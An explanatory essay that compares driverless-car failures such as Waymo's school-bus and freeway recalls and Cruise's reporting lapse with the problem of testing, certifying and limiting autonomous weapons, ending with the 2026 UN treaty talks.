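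A claim that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers would need the same kind of evidence that exists for self-driving cars. Waymo can divide a known number of crashes by a known number of miles, and do the same for human drivers. No army publishes how many objects its weapons have examined and how many of their strikes were wrong, and nobody has a comparable count for soldiers. The cars' record shows that learned software can outperform people at a dangerous task outside controlled conditions, but it can't show that a particular weapon does.

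### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations with cameras on the buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after media reports.

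The cars had identified the buses correctly. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation to the regulator that it had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus and should move on. The rules for waiting and for keeping out of the way were each sensible alone, and the fault appeared only when both applied.

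Waymo updated its whole fleet by 17 November and in December announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. In this industry a recall is often a software update that the company reports to the regulator. The update did not solve the problem. By late January Austin's count had reached 23, and Blad reports that the district said violations had continued after the recall. In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the repair had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have fixed the problem.

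The diagnosis may have been incomplete from the start. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025, but schools in Atlanta counted violations from May. At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had referred a doubtful case to a person, as many people want weapons to do, and the person gave the wrong answer.

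Waymo says its cars safely meet thousands of school buses a week, so the violations probably occurred in only a small share of encounters. People found the pattern because cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the schools reported them. An army would need similar monitoring to discover that its drones tended to attack ambulances, and nobody is likely to set that up on the front line.

### Quick restrictions and slow repairs

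On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for standing water but not stop it. Waymo tightened weather restrictions on all 3,791 vehicles the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The regulator estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected when a whole fleet runs the same software.

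Closed freeway lanes have proved harder. From early April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the company restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In this case, Waymo says it identified the problem itself and told the regulators.

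By November the cars were back on freeways and the problem had returned. California's motor vehicle department barred them from the state's freeways after three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for closed lanes and once because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

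Keeping cars away from a situation took hours, whereas teaching the software to handle it has taken months and at least two attempts. An army could also restrict its weapons quickly if it could still communicate with them, but the consequences would be more serious than the delays passengers face when a taxi company stays off freeways. Banning drones from farmland, for example, may leave enemy tanks there untouched.

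### When stopping is not safe

The usual fallback for a driverless car in trouble is to stop. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible. The industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision, and one that stops outside a fire station may delay an ambulance.

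The fallback can fail because nothing triggers it in time, as in Tempe, or because the software chooses the wrong way to stop. Cruise's car had two ways of stopping and had to diagnose the collision correctly to choose between them. A car that always stayed where it was after a collision would sometimes have blocked traffic, but it would not have dragged anyone. Koopman recommends that a car wait at least briefly for a remote assistant before moving after a crash.

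Stopping can cause problems, and engineers come under pressure to reduce them. The measures they take against needless stops could also cut short necessary ones. Uber delayed emergency braking because false alarms would have made its cars brake hard for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had hit its test cars from behind in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. Waymo's cars moved on from school buses because the software's designers did not want them to hold the buses up. Koopman suspects that Cruise's quick pullover had a similar origin, as the company had faced strong criticism for stranded cars that blocked the streets.

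For a weapon, the nearest equivalent to a car's stop is holding fire. When a drone is looking for parked tanks, holding fire is often the better fallback of the two, because it leaves everything on the ground as it was. But a person can stop a car partway through an error, and even the wheel check in San Francisco cut the dragging short. Nobody can interrupt a warhead once it has gone off, so a weapon has to hold fire before it makes the mistake.

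Armies will face the same pressure as the car companies. Soldiers will complain when a cautious drone fails to attack a real tank, but not when it correctly leaves a tractor alone, so designers who respond only to complaints will gradually make the weapon less cautious.

Like Arkin, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, would make use of the fact that a robot does not need to protect itself. Brookings reports that he proposes "tactical patience", in which a drone moves closer to check whether something is really a threat, even though an enemy might shoot it down. This seems one of the best safety arguments for unmanned weapons, although an army short of drones may not want to risk them.

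Waiting is much less useful for defending people against a missile. US Army Patriot crews now have to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces, but they typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode requirement protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer labels it correctly, and in 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

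### Aircraft, cars and weapons compared

| | Airliners | Driverless cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of environment | Mostly empty, controlled sky | Open streets, usually chosen and mapped in advance | Battlefields that change as people fight over them |
| Hostile interference | Growing, mainly against satellite navigation | Occasional vandalism and pranks | Constant, from an enemy trying to cause failures |
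| Safe state | Keep flying and land | Usually stop, though the place and timing matter | Hold fire, except when defending against an attack |
| Human fallback | Two trained pilots on board | Remote assistants, who may be too late or wrong | An operator with little time, or nobody |
| Visibility of errors | High after a crash, with flight recorders | High, with bystanders, police and many cameras | Often low, especially when the weapon destroys itself |
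| Duty to report | To outside investigators, though states often do it badly | To outside regulators, for crashes and safety defects | Mostly within the armed forces, often in secret |
| Speed of repair | Often months (20 for the 737 MAX) | Hours for a restriction, months for some faults | Potentially fast, if the army finds the fault and can reach the weapons |

The most obvious difference is that autonomous weapons face an enemy. Passers-by vandalised Uber's test cars twice in 18 months, but few people gain anything by making a taxi crash. An enemy would study a weapon's software and use decoys to mislead it, which construction crews don't do to Waymo's cars with their cones, and would keep doing so after each repair.

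A self-driving car, like an autonomous weapon, may leave people no way to take over once it is moving. Defense One compares a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon with a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, who decides whether to get in but not what the car does after that. The main difference is that the passenger, like a pilot, shares the risk of the machine's mistakes, while the soldier may be many kilometres away.

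The gap in reporting may matter most over time, because without reports nobody knows what to repair. The Cruise case shows that even a legal duty to report does not ensure full disclosure. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company left this out of the one-day and ten-day reports it had to file with the federal regulator. The lawyers it hired to investigate found no proof that its leaders had meant to deceive anyone. According to Cruise, staff discussed the dragging with the city's transport agency, police and fire department the day after the crash. In meetings with state and federal regulators that day, staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept the regulators from seeing the video clearly.

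California's motor vehicle department learned of it from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars on 2 November. The truth came out within weeks because the crash had happened on a public street, and the police and fire departments had seen the full video. After a mistaken strike behind enemy lines, the army that launched the weapon may hold the only recording, if there is one, and witnesses may have no way of reaching the engineers.

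## What testing can show and how use can be limited

Because an army may never learn of its weapons' mistakes in the field, it has to look for them beforehand. Tests can find many faults, but showing that wrong attacks are rare takes very many trials, and the result holds only for similar conditions. Armies can also limit where, how long and how often a weapon attacks, which reduces the harm from faults that testing did not find.

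### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a share *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a wrong attack is

(1 − p)^n.

Testers who have seen *n* clean trials want to know how high *p* could still be. They can look for the error rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

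(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who run 300 trials without an error can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 error-free trials. If the weapon makes one wrong attack during the tests, they need about 47,000 trials in all.

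A 95 per cent confidence level means that a weapon with an error rate above the standard would pass the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If an army tested 20 designs, all slightly worse than the standard, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. If they count each object a drone examines, a low error rate of one in 10,000 still means that a drone examining 1,000 objects per flight will attack a wrong target on about one flight in ten. Thirty flights would supply 30,000 objects, but these wouldn't be independent trials, because objects examined on the same flight share the same light and much the same ground.

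Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish that the cars are safe before the public uses them. Waymo's cars took years of commercial service to cover 57 million driverless miles, about a fifth of the 275 million.

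Tests are much better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. A weapon that fails half of its trials at dusk has only a 3 per cent chance of passing five in a row, so a few evening flights would probably expose the fault. Testers can therefore learn more from a handful of trials in difficult conditions than from another thousand in good weather.

### Why a clean record may not last

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet in use. Suppose a weapon completes 30,000 trials without error in familiar conditions, then goes to a front where 1 per cent of the objects are unfamiliar and it gets 40 per cent of those wrong. Its error rate there is 0.4 per cent, which is 40 times the 0.01 per cent limit that the tests seemed to establish. The statistical calculation was correct, but the tests didn't include the distribution shift.

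Testers can reduce this problem by testing each condition separately, but meeting the same standard in each of 20 combinations of weather, terrain and light would take 600,000 trials without a failure. Simulation could supply that many trials cheaply if simulated images were close enough to real ones, but simulated radar images often are not.

An enemy causes a different problem because he doesn't choose situations at random. If one decoy in 10,000 possible designs fools a weapon, random trials will rarely include it, but an enemy who finds it can build a thousand copies. Armies can hire a team to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses, so that engineers can try to fix them. If the team finds none, that shows only that it failed with the time and equipment it had. The rule of three can't be used to estimate an enemy's chance of finding one.

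The third difficulty comes from software updates. Strictly speaking, the 30,000 trials tested only one version of the software. An army that updated its drones every month would need about 1,000 new trials a day to test each version as thoroughly. In practice, engineers replay recorded sensor data through the new software and check that it still succeeds where the old version did. This is quick and catches many new faults, but not those that appear only in situations nobody has recorded.

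### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in force since January 2023, contains a requirement for each of these problems. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also test changes made after the first round of operational tests to make sure critical safety features still work. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the military must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use, and the developers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

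Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, it needs new approvals.

This senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised autonomous weapons that target objects to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The second exception probably covers much of a Patriot battery's missile defence, although the Patriot's errors are among the best documented of any such weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The testing requirements still apply in all these cases.

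The directive asks for "sufficient confidence" but does not set a maximum error rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. An official could accept an error rate of one in 100 or insist on one in 10,000, and the second would take 100 times as many trials to show. Outsiders can't easily find out which standard a weapon met. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

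The directive appears not to have changed in 2025. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, to keep pace with AI. The deadline passed on 3 September, but there seems to be no public sign of a new version.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a hurried rewrite could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, and ordinary testing rarely covers deliberate attempts to make a weapon kill bystanders.

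### Who does the testing

The directive gives much of the oversight to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office independent of the services that buy the weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and sets standards for collecting data once the weapons are in use. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Removing duplication may do no harm, although an independent review of a test is meant to repeat some of the work it checks.

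Plans from 2026 may give the users of autonomous weapons a larger role in testing them. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force will be responsible for the weapons' operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a proposed command for autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests. Users know what a weapon must do in war and have good reason to reject one that doesn't work, but they have less reason to delay one that works well and occasionally hits a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor.

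Hegseth also signed a memo in September 2026 to speed up approval of weapons against drones, not all of which are autonomous. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Someone therefore has to judge whether a software update is a material change. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is fair, since troops can also die while they wait for a defence against drones.

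For an October 2026 report, Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring, nobody will know when a weapon is operating outside the conditions it was tested in.

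### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising each attack

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would rely more on testing than on a human operator. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human control", a phrase many campaigners use, has no agreed meaning, and that such control often depends on people doing things they do badly. A pilot under fire has a few seconds to interpret a picture, and even an alert person takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

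She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. People in authority would first certify that a target is legitimate and that a weapon may attack it under specified conditions. The weapon's designers would separately have to prove that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

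Cummings says that cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk already meet this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets, but that software for recognising moving targets fell far short of it in 2019. She also wants to end American weapon makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they would share the burden of proving their products safe.

Her argument is strongest where human control is a formality, as it was for some Patriot crews. A comparative standard may also be easier to test than an absolute one. If soldiers attacked wrongly in 2 per cent of comparable cases and a weapon in 1 per cent, about 1,000 representative trials would usually be enough to show the difference, far fewer than the 30,000 needed to test a limit of one wrong attack in 10,000.

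But without a count of soldiers' errors, the standard has no baseline. Cummings herself says that engineers don't know how to test learned software for possible errors or predict when it will misidentify something. Recognition software has improved since 2019, but a certificate would still depend on the conditions tested and would lose its value when the enemy or the software changed.

The Tomahawk also supports her case less than it seems to. People choose its target in advance, so its record is evidence about guidance, not about whether a weapon will choose targets well by itself.

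Certification at the first level can fail too. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the mistake. Cummings rightly argues from this case that such errors happen before a pilot is involved. Yet a few weeks earlier, an officer steering a weapon by camera had noticed that his coordinates were those of a church. An army could certify a weapon and still have a person watch it where that person has a camera picture, a working link and enough time.

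### Limits for failures that nobody foresaw

A limit on use reduces the damage the weapon could do, whatever the fault turns out to be, so no one has to know in advance what will go wrong.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs the army | What jamming does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside a set boundary | Targets escape by leaving the area | False satellite signals can make the weapon misjudge where the boundary is |
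| Duration | Attacks long after launch, when people and vehicles have moved | Less time to search | Nothing, if the timer is on board |
| Target type | Attacks on whatever the software recognises as a forbidden type | The weapon ignores other enemies | Nothing directly, though a decoy can imitate a permitted target |
| Number of attacks | A long series of wrong attacks | More weapons for the same number of targets | Nothing, if each weapon keeps its own count |
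| Recall | Attacks after people have noticed an error | A radio link, which can reveal positions | Blocks the order |
| Self-deactivation | Later harm from a lost or forgotten weapon | The loss of weapons that might still find a target | Can set it off early, if the trigger is a lost signal |

A smaller search area gives a drone fewer chances to mistake something else for a target. Suppose there is one unfamiliar harvester per five square kilometres. A drone that may search a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres has about 16 harvesters it could mistake for tanks, while one confined to a radius of 1 kilometre has fewer than one on average. But to use the smaller circle, the army must know much more precisely where the tanks are. A boundary also protects only the people outside it, so a small circle around the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have protected the people buying petrol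 there.

A time limit mainly protects against changes in the situation since it was last checked. An officer who checked a road for refugees ten minutes ago knows more about it than one who checked it six hours ago. A timer is also simple and hard to jam. Even the clock at Dhahran, which was a third of a second wrong after 100 hours, would have been accurate enough to end a one-hour mission.

Limits on target type depend on the software identifying targets correctly. A rule against attacking people would stop a drone from striking a farmer it recognised as a person, but not from striking a harvester with a farmer inside if it mistook the harvester for a tank. Limits on target type help more if the permitted targets look and behave unlike anything civilian, as some military radars do.

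A cap on the number of attacks each weapon can make works for a single weapon but does little for a fleet. A thousand drones that each attack once can still make a thousand wrong attacks. An army could instead send 50, film what they hit and have someone review the film before sending the next 50. A fault shared by all the drones would then cause at most 50 wrong attacks before someone had a chance to notice. This would slow the offensive and warn the enemy.

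Jamming affects recall most seriously, because people who have noticed an error can no longer reach the weapon. Engineers can instead make the weapon stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, so that a jammed weapon lands or disarms itself. But the enemy could then disable the whole fleet with a jammer, so Russia and Ukraine will probably prefer drones that carry on without a signal. That leaves only the limits on board, of which the timer and the attack count work without an outside signal or a correct label.

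The directive already requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else to stop or ask an operator. Again, it leaves others to set the numbers. A treaty can set them. The 1996 protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. By the rule of three, a maker could show this by testing 3,000 mines without a failure. Mines don't move or change their software, so they are much easier to test than a drone that looks for tanks.

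### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others. In its 2021 position, the ICRC describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The restrictions would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, confine use to places without civilians, and require that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

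The proposal depends largely on what counts as predictable. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path a shooter can foresee. By that comparison, almost any weapon with learned recognition software would fail, since nobody can predict when it will mistake a harvester for a tank. But the ICRC's description refers to effects, and limits on use can make effects predictable even when the software isn't. If a drone can attack only once, within ten minutes, over a stretch of desert containing only enemy armour, its users know roughly the worst it can do.

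States would still have to agree on how much predictability is enough. Requiring test evidence could help if the rule also specified the test conditions and the acceptable error rate.

### What the experts agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument.

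The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. They describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that the law of war applies, and require human judgement and control. They also include measures to reduce risk, from development to use. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, which is close to the ICRC's idea of predictability.

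The agreement was possible partly because it did not bind any state. On the day of adoption, Turkey said it was joining on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

### The Geneva conference in November

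The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 states supported such rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should bind states, according to A News. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker word, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop".

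Supporters of binding rules argue that waiting makes them harder to achieve. Campaigners warn in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that armies will come to depend on these weapons before any limits exist. Austria says that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a clear aim won't settle the remaining disputes. A News reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

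Russia argues that existing law covers weapons with AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for extra restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form that takes. It also says such weapons could reduce the harm of war. The Los Angeles Times attributes Russia's position, and that of the United States, to a wish for more freedom to develop the weapons.

Russia's claim about reducing harm could be true for some weapons, but it depends on error rates that armies don't publish. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no number of trials a weapon must pass without error and no limit on how long it may search.

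A binding treaty would not apply to Russia or the United States, two of the countries developing these weapons, unless they joined. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because an attack limit can be a single line of software that an army could change the night before an operation. They could more easily verify physical limits, such as a battery that lasts 20 minutes or an airframe that carries one warhead.
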